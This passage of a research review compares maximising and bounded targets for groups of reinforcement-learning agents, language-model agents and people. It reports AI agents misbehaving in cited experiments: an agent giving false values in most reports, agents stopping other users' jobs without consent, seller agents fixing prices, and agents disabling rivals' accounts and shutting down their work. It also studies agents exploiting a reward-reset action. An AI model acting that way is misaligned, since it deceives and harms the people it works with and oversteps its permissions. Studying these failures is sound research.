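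Jin and colleagues prove that the resulting objective is a lower bound on the group's total return, so increasing it raises the group's guaranteed minimum return. In simulated social dilemmas, their agents performed about as well as agents that shared their policies or their estimates of future reward.

The outcome depends on how much weight agents give to suggestions. Each fisher in the earlier example would be best off if the other three used nothing, so if all four obeyed the suggestions, nobody would fish. The method also relies on agents being trained to take suggestions into account. An owner who cares only about their own agent's return could have it send suggestions and ignore those it receives.

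### Bounded and homeostatic rewards

Many bounded rewards are modelled on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature within a healthy range. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes homeostatic reinforcement learning as rewarding an agent for reducing the distance between its internal state and a setpoint. If the setpoint for food is 10, for example, an agent that goes from 4 to 7 receives 3, and one that goes from 10 to 13 loses 3. Other designs penalise the agent for every step it spends outside an acceptable range. In both cases the agent still maximises its reward, but having as much as possible no longer earns the most reward.

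A bounded reward removes the reason to take more, but it may not protect the other agents. Suppose each fisher's reward is highest when its payoff is exactly 5. If the other three use 0.69 each, the fourth can earn 5 by using either 0.69 or about 7.24. The larger amount cuts each of the others' payoffs from 5 to about 0.5, but the fourth fisher's reward is the same either way. The payoff targets discussed earlier avoided this problem because they came with a rule to use no more than necessary.

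An agent with a bounded target also needs to know how much it already has, because an agent trying to finish with 10 points should act differently at 3 points than at 9, even if everything else is the same. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, let their agent observe a running total of its past rewards. A single trained agent could then reach various requested scores in the video game Pong, instead of always scoring as high as possible. This shows that a learner can aim for a set level, at least when it acts alone.

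In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) built tests in which agents search a small grid for food, drink and other objects. In the homeostatic tests, an agent loses points if it has eaten too little or too much, and it can observe its own food level. Pihlakas trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms for about a million steps each, and compared them with the language model GPT-4o mini, a set of handwritten rules and an agent that moved at random. The table gives average scores on layouts not used in training.

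| Test | Random agent | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with penalties for too little or too much | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food that regrows more slowly when scarce | 9.04 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Two agents sharing one food source | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The best trained agents and GPT-4o mini gathered unlimited food almost perfectly, but did no better than the random agent when overeating carried a penalty. The handwritten rules show that a good score was possible. Testing the trained agents on the layout they had trained on raised the best score slightly, to −72.91. The result for GPT-4o mini comes from a single trial.

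In the test with regrowing food, the random agent did best because it took a while to find any food, which gave the food time to spread. The handwritten rules did worst because they did little to let the food regrow. This test had no upper limit on eating, and it shows how an agent can deplete a resource even when no other agent is using it.

In the only test with two agents, just one could eat at a time, and each gained points for letting the other eat. GPT-4o mini did much better than the trained agents, although the best of these reached −3.64 when the layout stayed the same. The test cannot show whether a bounded reward makes agents better at sharing, because it had no penalty for overeating and the points for letting the other agent eat made each agent's reward depend on the other's result.

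Language models may also exceed a bound stated in plain words. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku to keep a randomly fluctuating quantity near a target for 100 steps. Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often did well at first and then kept increasing one of them without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised a quantity with a target of 100 to more than 10,000. Near the end, it added 320 units in a single step, receiving a reward of 320 for consumption and a penalty of over 100,000 for exceeding the target.

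Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been continuing the pattern of their own recent actions, or reverting to a habit of maximising, but they did not test these explanations. They describe types of failure but do not report how often they occurred overall. Both models are small and date from 2024, so current models may do better.

### Whether a bounded reward resists exploitation

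A bounded reward might give an agent little reason to game it, because the agent can collect only so much. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with a single agent that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Completing the task brought a reward of up to 1. The agent also had three needs that grew over time: to see new views, to pick up an object and to open a door. It received a reward whenever its overall level of need fell and a penalty whenever that level rose.

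These rewards and penalties add up to the level of need at the start minus the level at the end. If the level goes from 0.75 to 0.5, up to 0.6 and then down to 0.2, the agent receives 0.25, −0.1 and 0.4, a total of 0.55. Since the level starts at 0.75 and cannot go below zero, the total can never exceed 0.75.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all their needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 training runs with this action produced an agent that reliably solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 runs without it. In a second task, the figures were 0 of 20 with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

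Solving the task was still the best policy. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. In a check made after the experiments, Metoyer found a way to earn at least 1.46 on each of 200 layouts by resetting the needs once or twice and also reaching the goal. The trained agents earned only about 0.7, so they were failing to maximise their reward.

The agents' behaviour stayed close to random. When needs grew slowly, they used the reset less often than a random agent would, so they had not simply learned to reset their needs all the time. Metoyer suggests that an agent acting almost at random resets its needs often enough to collect most of the bounded reward, so the rare reward for reaching the goal has too little influence on what it learns. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

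In one setting, 11 of 20 agents learned the task from the task reward alone. Adding the bounded reward raised the number to 20, but also adding the reset action reduced it to 1. Penalising each reset restored performance.

| Cost of each reset | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

The agents' recovery at a penalty of 0.1 contradicted Metoyer's prediction that they would keep using the reset and mostly fail. They still learned more slowly than agents without the reset action. All these results come from one learning algorithm, PPO, in two small grid worlds with a single agent. They show that a bounded reward can fail even when exploiting it is not the best policy, but they don't show how often this would happen with other learning algorithms or in groups of agents.

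### What a designer has to know

To use difference rewards, a designer needs a good measure of the collective outcome, control over every agent's reward and a fair idea of whom each agent affects. The estimate of what would have happened without the agent can be wrong, as long as the agent cannot influence the error. A faulty measure of the collective outcome does more damage. Suppose the health service had measured its overall result by the number of emergency patients seen within four hours. If hospitals do not affect one another's numbers, each hospital's difference reward is its own number, so a hospital is still rewarded for admitting patients after three hours and 58 minutes.

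A bounded reward can work without a measure for the whole group or a model of how agents affect one another, but the designer has to choose a suitable level and find the shortcuts agents could take to reach it. Metoyer could penalise resets because the reset was a known, separate action. It would be harder to penalise a shortcut that looks like ordinary work or that nobody has noticed.

The evidence for difference rewards is stronger than the evidence for bounded rewards, because Wolpert and Tumer measured a group's result while changing only the reward. None of the experiments with bounded rewards compared a group's result with and without the bound. They either used single agents or, in Pihlakas's sharing test, left out the upper bound.

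A designer who trusts the measure of the collective outcome only up to a point could combine the two approaches by capping the group's reward. Suppose the fishers' reward stops growing once social welfare reaches 20. If they start from low use, they can stop at a total use of about 2.8. This protects the group if the measure is misleading above 20, but if the measure is accurate, the fishers give up the last 5 units of welfare without gaining anything.

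## Experiments with language-model agents that share resources

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a calendar or a job scheduler, to carry out a task. Its user usually states the target in ordinary words, and the agent has to work out what counts as success and when to stop. Researchers could therefore compare maximising with satisficing fairly easily, by telling some agents to raise a metric as far as possible and others to reach a set level of it, while changing nothing else. A limited search found no experiment that does this. Studies so far have varied whose interests the agents serve, what they know about a limit, or how many of them share the work.

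### Instructions to maximise

Early experiments used simple games. GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues presented in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), tested whether groups of language-model agents could share a resource without exhausting it. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) uses a similar setting and comes closest to the missing comparison between satisficing and maximising. Some of its agents start with the norm "Maximize your catch" and others with "Preserve the lake for future generations". But the second norm sets a different aim rather than a lower catch target, so a difference between the two groups would not show the effect of a modest catch target.

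Agents explicitly instructed to maximise seem to behave much as theory predicts. In a game from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents bid for shares of a resource. Each agent's share is its bid divided by the total of all bids, and its profit is the value of that share minus the bid. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its profit for the current round only. According to the paper, the agents choose their best responses and eventually reach the Nash equilibrium, apart from small random deviations. With four agents and a resource worth 100, each bids 18.75 at equilibrium and keeps 6.25, so the group keeps 25. If all four bid 1 instead, they would divide the resource in the same way but keep 96 in total. Everyday instructions seldom give agents the profit formula or rule out thinking ahead, as this prompt does.

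### Five agents on one server

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, set up a similar conflict over a fixed capacity. Five agents, which handle images, text, video, code and voice, share a server with 20 units of computing power per round. Each agent requests between 2 and 8 units and does better work with more. Every agent gets what it requested unless the requests total more than 20, in which case the server multiplies each request by (20/total)<sup>2</sup>.

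| Each agent requests | Total requested | Each agent receives | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 8 | 40 | 2 | 10 |

The agents face a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma. If all five request 8, each gets no more than if all had requested the minimum, but a single agent gains by requesting more, whatever the others request. For example, if the other four request 4 each, an agent that raises its request from 4 to 8 receives about 5.6 units, and the others drop to about 2.8 each. A maximiser that considers only the current round will therefore request 8.

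Huang and colleagues gave every agent the goals of doing its own task well and keeping total requests within capacity. One prompt put the agent's own task first, another put the capacity limit first, and a third gave no order of priority. Each version ran for five rounds. The system lost the most efficiency when the prompt put the agent's own task first. The other two prompts reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. Some agents kept their requests high even though they received a report after each round on how much the server had cut. Huang and colleagues conclude that rewording prompts cannot remove the problem, and that such systems may need hard limits or better ways to coordinate.

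The three prompts do not fully support that conclusion. All of them stated the limit for the group, and none specified what level an agent should accept for itself. An agent that cannot talk to the others does not know its share of the 20 units. A prompt instructing each agent to stop at 4 would have tested a good-enough individual target. The experiment instead shows that agents do somewhat better when they give the group's limit more weight, which is mainly a change in whose target they consider.

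Agents that put the group first can also conflict over how to divide the result. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, one agent knew the values of the squares on a map and reported them to a second agent, which chose a square first. Both were to maximise the team's score and, subject to that, their own. The informed agent gave false values in 72 of 128 reports. In the four rounds the paper describes in detail, its false reports changed who got what but did not lower the team's score. The pair collected the highest total available each time, with the informed agent taking the square worth 2 and its partner getting one worth 1.

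### One agent per user, or one for everybody

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a more everyday situation, in which several people each send their own agent to use a shared resource. They built 77 scenarios in four environments and tested up to five models in each. They compared teams in which each agent serves one user, with and without a way to exchange messages, to a control in which a single agent, the coordinator, receives every user's request.

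In the first environment, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model produces. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is only 100 million. All the jobs start automatically. If nobody intervenes, they use up the budget after about five hours, when jobs that take 15 hours are only about a third complete, so somebody has to stop some of them early. One researcher has 40 routine jobs and says that the agent can drop as many of them as it needs to. Another says that hers can wait until Friday. Without these two researchers' jobs, the budget covers all 40 of the third researcher's jobs, which are for an important launch review, and five of the ten that the fourth wants for a paper.

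Paliskara and colleagues scored each group by the value of its completed work, as a percentage of the best possible plan. These are the averages over 25 scenarios for two Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic:

| Model | Coordinator | Team with messages | Team without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also scored lower, and a regression linked the drop to low participation, late starts and especially tokens spent on jobs that never finished. Because the jobs start by themselves, an idle agent uses as much of the budget as a greedy one that defends its own user's jobs until the budget runs out. Idleness and greed therefore can't be told apart from the final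 score.

Some agents also took resources from others in ways that may have helped the group. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. One likely reason is that stopping any job frees tokens for the rest. The people whose jobs were stopped would probably not see this as an improvement, and Paliskara and colleagues treat the behaviour as undesirable. The comparison shows only a correlation, and it relies on a Claude model's judgement of whether the other agent had agreed.

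Adding a leader helped more reliably. The leader had no jobs of its own and was told to create the most value by the end of the episode. In some teams only the leader could change jobs, while in others it gave advice. Teams with either kind of leader beat leaderless teams at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the leader was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, its team outperformed the coordinator in groups of four and eight users. Because the leader maximises the group's result, this finding supports changing whose result an agent maximises rather than lowering its target.

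The leader's advantage over the coordinator may come from their different instructions. The leader was told to spend the budget where it would do "the most good per token" and not to aim for equal shares, whereas the coordinator's request ended with "Do your best for everyone". The coordinator also fell well short of the optimum despite having no rival agents, so part of the teams' shortfall may come from the difficulty of planning the work.

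In the second environment, four users each want a bug fix in a software release, but the test machines cannot test all the fixes before the deadline. Teams delivered 81% of the best achievable value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinator. When a team merged two fixes, it handled the more valuable one first in only 19–49% of cases, while the coordinator did so in 97–100%. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents the release manager's order of priority and had a leader drop the last fix. Teams reached 97% with both models, although this test had only five episodes per scenario. Without a leader, Opus 5 agents did about as well when they knew the order, and Sonnet 5 agents did when they were also told to drop the last fix. Every agent still served a single user, so much of the loss seems to have come from the lack of a common ranking rather than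 an unwillingness to give way.

### Agents that settle for too little

In the clinic environment, some agents did badly because they accepted too little for their own users. Urgent patients contact a clinic that has no free appointments. To fit one in, an agent has to rebook a routine patient and tell that patient about the change. The group succeeds if the urgent patient gets an appointment by the deadline and the routine patient gets a new one. The facts about a patient's urgency arrive in a single call in half of the scenarios and over two to five calls in the other half. The table gives success rates for the coordinator and for teams that could exchange messages.

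| Model | One call: coordinator | One call: team | Several calls: coordinator | Several calls: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

The gap widened most for the GPT models when the facts arrived in pieces, which suggests that those agents had trouble combining information. Teams without a message channel, which could still leave information in shared patient notes, did as well as or better than teams with one for every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, teams without the channel succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for teams with it.

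When Sonnet 5 agents missed an urgent patient's deadline, they often offered a substitute, such as a place on a waiting list, advice on self-care or a referral to the emergency department. Opus 5 agents tended to book a later day and leave the routine appointments unchanged. In the scenarios with several calls, for 57% of the patients that Opus 5 missed, the agent handling the case had all the facts by its last action and still did not book the patient in time. This looks like satisficing with too low an aspiration level, although Paliskara and colleagues do not describe it that way.

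The researchers then told every agent not to accept any alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success across all the scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, higher than the coordinator's 84.3% and 74.2%. The rule about same-day visits is close to setting a higher target for each agent's own patient, so the result conflicts with the idea that modest individual standards protect the group. But all three sets of instructions the researchers tried combined that rule with others, so its separate effect is unknown.

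Teams failed for a different reason in the fourth environment, where groups of users arranged a shared meal, reservation or trip and one of them made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In nearly every episode somebody sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when it ordered only 47–67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, 73% of the failed episodes succeeded with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% in a plain rerun. Letting only a leader check out did no better than a plain rerun. A leader can decide whose job comes first, but it can still place an order before reading its messages.

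These experiments do not isolate the effect of individual targets. Replacing a coordinator with a team changes the number of agents, what each one knows and whose interests it serves, all at once. The agents also had no instruction to maximise anything for their own users, who made ordinary requests and sometimes said they could wait.

### When agents can see a limit

A limit on requests may protect a shared resource, but it also gives agents a number to aim at. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) tested this with a one-round game called Resource Commons. Four agents share 100 units of computing power. Each sees what all four tasks need and are worth, then submits one request. If the requests total more than 100, the agents receive proportional shares. In two versions, the system reduces any request above 30 to 30, and the agents know the number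 in only one of them.

The next table covers agents whose tasks needed less than 30 units. It shows how many of 256 decisions in each condition were requests for exactly 30 units.

| Agent's objective | Cap hidden | Cap visible | Cap visible, plus an instruction to request only what the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Total welfare | 2 | 16 | 0 |

The allocation rule stayed the same when the cap became visible, so the extra requests for 30 must come from knowing the cap. An agent that needs 22 units but asks for 30 seems to have treated the cap as a suggested amount, much as employees' results can bunch at a threshold. The effect was small, since only about 6% of decisions in the most affected condition were requests for 30. A cap also differs from an individual target because nobody asked the agents to reach it. A target might attract more agents, but the game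 did not include one.

Abdullah X also compared results for one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, when its objective was total welfare. The overclaim ratio in the table measures how much more agents asked for than they needed.

| Rule | Efficiency | Average overclaim ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.825 | 0.639 |
| Hidden cap of 30 | 0.958 | 0.022 |
| Visible cap of 30 | 0.903 | 0.071 |
| Visible cap, plus an instruction to request only what the task needs | 0.930 | 0 |
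| Higher price when demand is high | 0.968 | 0.036 |

Both caps worked better than no cap, but efficiency was lower when the agents could see the number. This fits the idea that agents treat a threshold as a target. But excessive requests cannot fully explain the difference, because these requests stopped when the agents were told to request only what the task needed, and efficiency was still lower than with the hidden cap. Abdullah X also chose this comparison after seeing the main results. With a single model and several possible comparisons, a difference of this size could be due to chance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

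Another post hoc result from the same model counts against the view that agents should simply maximise the group's result. Without a cap, GPT-4.1 Mini agents reached an efficiency of 0.997 when they pursued their own payoffs and 0.825 when they pursued total welfare. The selfish agents asked for no more than they needed. Some of the agents pursuing total welfare reasoned that, since the whole system mattered, they should request enough to cover demand beyond their own task. Suppose four agents need 25 units each, and one asks for 100 while the rest ask for 25. It receives about 57 units and can use only 25, while the others get about 14 each. The group loses out even though all four agents aim for its best result, because one has misunderstood its role.

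### Diffusion of responsibility

The idle agents in the token-budget experiment may have left the work to one another. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. An AI agent shows it when it would prevent a harm if it worked alone but does not do so in a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this in teams with a common goal, where no agent had a user of its own to protect.

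In the main test, a project manager divided a programming job among eight coders. The team had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The two goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 95% of the cases in the test set meant treating at least 27 of 100 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445, so no program could meet both goals.

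The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The shortfall was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the two weaker models. Both goals were set levels rather than instructions to maximise, but the teams' results still differed from the single agent's. Missing more cases also made the programs cheaper, so the teams had chosen a different compromise between the two goals. Srinivasan and colleagues count this compromise as worse because they use the single agent's choice as their standard.

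The researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so the behaviours account for about 84% of the gap. This supports diffusion of responsibility as an explanation, but not conclusively, because the researchers did not vary the behaviours at random and the language model had access to the outcome of each run.

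The best remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. Teams again tested and fixed less than single agents, but this consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

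Paliskara and colleagues likewise consider their token-budget results consistent with no agent taking responsibility for the shared budget. But in their experiment, an agent that did nothing kept its own user's jobs running, so inaction could serve a private interest. Agents can leave work undone for selfish reasons even when they all know that the group depends on it. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents had five rounds to divide three compulsory steps among themselves, or the project would fail. When two steps earned 1 point each and the third earned 5 for the same time, all three runs failed because agents waited for others to take the low-reward steps. Naming a responsible agent can fix a lack of ownership, but these steps may only have needed higher rewards.

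### Identical agents and incompatible goals

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, which can overload a shared system even if each choice looks harmless. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how 18 of 30 agents in a group independently gave a branch of their code the same name. In another test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

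Anthropic presents this flood as a failure caused by conformity. It also resembles overuse in the shared fishing ground, because an agent that checks more often may get ahead of the others. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart by testing a group of identical agents. They could test a group of different models, where conformity should weaken but the advantage of frequent checking would remain.

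Agents that maximise their own results do not always compete. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched one another's prices to the penny without it by watching a public list. Like the cartels in Radner's model, the sellers gained at their customers' expense.

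A target with a clear stopping point can also cause conflict if the agents cannot all reach it. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, but did not tell them about one another. It did not ask them to maximise anything, and each could have stopped once the program was in its language. But only one could succeed, just as the four fishers could not all earn 7. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the rival versions.

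Across 120 runs per model, the conflict ended in a truce in 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 it ended by force or was never settled. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which version performed best, and the losers then gave up the targets their users had set.

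## Laboratory experiments with people working towards goals

Psychologists can randomly give people different goals for the same task, so their experiments come closer to isolating the effect of a target than experiments with language models do. But people do not always follow instructions literally. Someone told to "do your best", which is an instruction to maximise, may stop at whatever they consider a decent effort. In 1990, the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed nearly 400 studies of goal setting. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, describe this research as firm evidence that people perform better with a specific, difficult goal, such as selling 50 magazine subscriptions, than with a vague one. Many people told to maximise therefore seem to satisfice at a level they choose themselves.

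The tasks in those studies included anagrams, sit-ups and drilling, in which one person's result does not depend on anyone else's. A goal that makes one person work harder may have a different effect on a group whose members depend on each other's work.

### Building a tower together

In a 1990 experiment, Terence Mitchell and William Silver had groups build towers. They gave some groups a goal for each member, some a goal for the whole group, some both, and some no specific goal. Groups whose members had only individual goals cooperated less and performed worse.

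Rosenbaum (1980), in *Group productivity and process*, had 210 students work in threes and stack blocks into either a single tower or separate ones. In a shared tower, a member who steadies the structure or waits for a colleague to finish helps the group but adds nothing to their own count of blocks. A member with an individual goal therefore has a reason to push in with the next block, much as the workers in the earlier model had a reason not to help each other. That reason would disappear if each member built their own tower.

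In *Goals, strategies, and group performance*, Van Mierlo and Kleingeld (2010) ran two more tower experiments with Mitchell and Silver's four kinds of goal. Groups with individual goals again cooperated little and performed poorly. Unexpectedly, groups with no specific goal cooperated a lot and did well.

To explain this, van Mierlo and Kleingeld separated a goal's referent (the individual or the group) from its specificity (whether it names a definite level). Their analysis suggests that the referent affected performance by making members cooperate or compete, while specificity affected it by changing how they traded speed against accuracy. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the comparison between goals, because the researchers chose each group's goal but could only observe how much its members then cooperated or hurried.

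An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Suppose a group that works carefully can place 40 blocks in the time allowed, and each block has a 0.5% chance of bringing the tower down. The tower has about an 82% chance of surviving, so if a collapse leaves nothing, the expected result is about 33 blocks. A group that hurries can place 50 blocks, but each has a 2% chance of causing a collapse. Its tower has a 36% chance of surviving, and the expected result is about 18 blocks. Yet if the goal is 50, the group can reach it only by hurrying. People who care mainly about reaching a difficult goal can have good reason to take risks that lower the average result.

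A specific target can also get in the way of learning. In *Goal setting in teams* (2013), 80 teams of four worked on a simulated command-and-control task. Teams with a specific learning goal (a target for how well they understood the task) performed worse than both teams that were free to do their best at learning and teams with a specific performance goal. Both gaps were larger when the task was more complex. All of these were team goals, so members pursuing their own results did not cause the harm.

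### Egocentric and groupcentric goals

*The effect of goal setting on group performance* (Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends, 2011) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of many experiments. It measures each effect by d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary. If comparison groups build towers of 20 blocks on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a d of 0.80 means that groups with the goal average 24 blocks. If results follow a bell curve, the average group with the goal does better than about 79% of the comparison groups.

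| Type of goal | Average d | Margin | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, difficult group goal, compared with a nonspecific goal | 0.80 | ±0.35 | 23 |
| All group goals | 0.56 | ±0.19 | 49 |
| Egocentric individual goal | −1.75 | ±0.60 | 6 |
| Groupcentric individual goal | 1.20 | ±1.03 | 4 |

An egocentric goal is an individual goal to maximise one's own performance, such as placing as many blocks as possible. A groupcentric goal is an individual goal to maximise one's contribution to the group's performance, such as adding as much height as possible to the shared tower. A groupcentric goal resembles the difference reward, except that people have to judge their own contribution.

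With the same invented towers, a d of −1.75 would reduce the average from 20 blocks to about 11, and a d of 1.20 would raise it to 26. Both kinds of goal require a person to maximise somebody's result, but the effect on the group apparently depends on whose result it is. This supports changing what a target refers to.

Easy and moderately difficult group goals led to better performance than nonspecific ones, but difficult group goals led to a larger improvement. This is evidence against making targets easier in general. When a target already refers to the group, making it more demanding seems to help.

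However, those easy targets were group goals, while the strong claim for satisficing concerns modest individual targets in groups whose members affect one another. The averages for individual goals are split into egocentric and groupcentric goals, but the egocentric average combines hard and easy goals. Members who each had to place only five blocks might have had plenty of time to steady the tower.

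Negotiation experiments come closer to testing this. According to Schweitzer and colleagues, challenging goals improved negotiators' own results in one study (Northcraft, Neale and Earley, 1994) but lowered the two sides' joint profit in another (Huber and Neale, 1987). If two people have $10 to divide and each insists on at least $6, they cannot agree and their joint profit is zero, which is the same problem that four fishers have when each needs to earn 7. If each insists on only $4, they can agree, so in this case the height of individual targets affects the group's result.

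The averages for individual goals also rest on very little evidence. The average for groupcentric goals comes from four effects, so one unusual experiment can change it substantially. If one effect had a d of 3.0 and the other three averaged 0.6, the unweighted average would still be 1.20. The margin for groupcentric goals runs from 0.17 to 2.23, or from a barely noticeable benefit to a very large one. The margin for egocentric goals, from −2.35 to −1.15, is clearly below zero, but six effects cannot cover many kinds of task.

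Kleingeld and colleagues expected the effect of group goals to vary with how much members depended on one another, but they found no such difference. This does not contradict the mathematical models, in which interdependence makes individual maximising harmful. A group goal refers to everybody's result, so it gives members no reason to take from a colleague.

A later experiment by Farrar, Libby and Thorne (2015), *Groupcentric budget goals, budget-based incentive contracts, and additive group tasks*, found an advantage for groupcentric goals where the models give no reason to expect one. It used an additive task, in which the group's result is the sum of what its members produce, and every participant had an individual contract that tied pay to a budget goal. If members cannot help or hinder one another, those who maximise their own output also maximise the total. Yet groups with groupcentric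 goals outperformed groups with egocentric goals, whether or not the egocentric goals came with a group goal. Farrar and colleagues suggest that egocentric goals may reinforce an individualistic outlook. If so, a goal's wording can affect how hard people work for a group as well as whether they get in one another's way.

A goal can affect whether people pursue their own result or the group's, even when it sets no target level. *When those who know do share* compares an instruction to solve a task with an instruction to perform well together as a group. Participants given the group goal shared information more readily.

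A group goal may not be enough if people still gain by acting selfishly. *Strategic Self-Regulation in Groups* cites earlier research in which group goals did not have their usual benefit in social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Announcing a goal of 6 for the pair in that game does not change either player's own payoffs. The paper proposes that groups also make if-then plans that specify when and how they will act.

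*Planning and Performance in Small Groups* reports two experiments with if-then plans, in a test of physical endurance where the group's result depended on its weakest member. Groups with an if-then plan did better than groups with almost the same goal and strategy but no such plan, because their members talked to each other more cooperatively, not because they were more committed to the goal.

More recent research has not settled how much team goals help. *Team performance goals and team performance* (2026) describes the findings as mixed and attributes this partly to researchers using two different definitions of a team performance goal. An average across studies may therefore combine goals that work differently.

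### Stretch goals in a simulated airline

A group that worked hard could reach most of the difficult goals in these experiments. Stretch goals, by contrast, look unreachable with present methods. Their advocates argue that this forces people to look for new methods, and usually cite companies that set such a goal and succeeded. In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017) object that these companies were chosen because they succeeded, so the examples omit the companies that tried and failed.

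To include the failures, they ran two experiments with a computer simulation of People Express, an American airline. Participants took over a start-up airline and set its aircraft orders, hiring, fares, marketing spending and breadth of service every quarter. An airline that added aircraft faster than trained staff lost service quality, then customers, and could go bankrupt. Everybody began with the same resources and the simulation had no chance events, so differences in profit came entirely from the participants' decisions.

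In the first study, managers on an executive MBA course worked in teams of two or three. Half the teams had a moderate goal of $60 million in total profit over ten years, and half had a stretch goal of $315 million. In pilot tests, the median participant had reached the moderate goal and the top tenth had reached the stretch goal. In the second study, 59 students ran airlines alone and earned small bonuses for meeting their goals. Participants played the ten years three times, and the researchers compared results from the third round.

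Stretch goals made results much more uneven. In the first study, the median team with a stretch goal earned only $6 million, while the mean was $144 million. For teams with moderate goals, the median and the mean were both between $112 million and $120 million. In the second study, students with stretch goals had a median profit of $185 million and a mean of $362 million, compared with $138 million and $149 million for those with moderate goals. Stretch goals about doubled the standard deviation in the first study and more than quadrupled it in the second. Only 19% of teams and 13% of students with stretch goals reached them.

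Gary and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference in median or mean profit between stretch and moderate goals. They also divided mean profit by its standard deviation to adjust for risk. This ratio was lower with stretch goals in both studies. In the second study it was 0.67 with stretch goals and 1.31 with moderate ones, a statistically reliable difference. In the first study the difference could have been due to chance.

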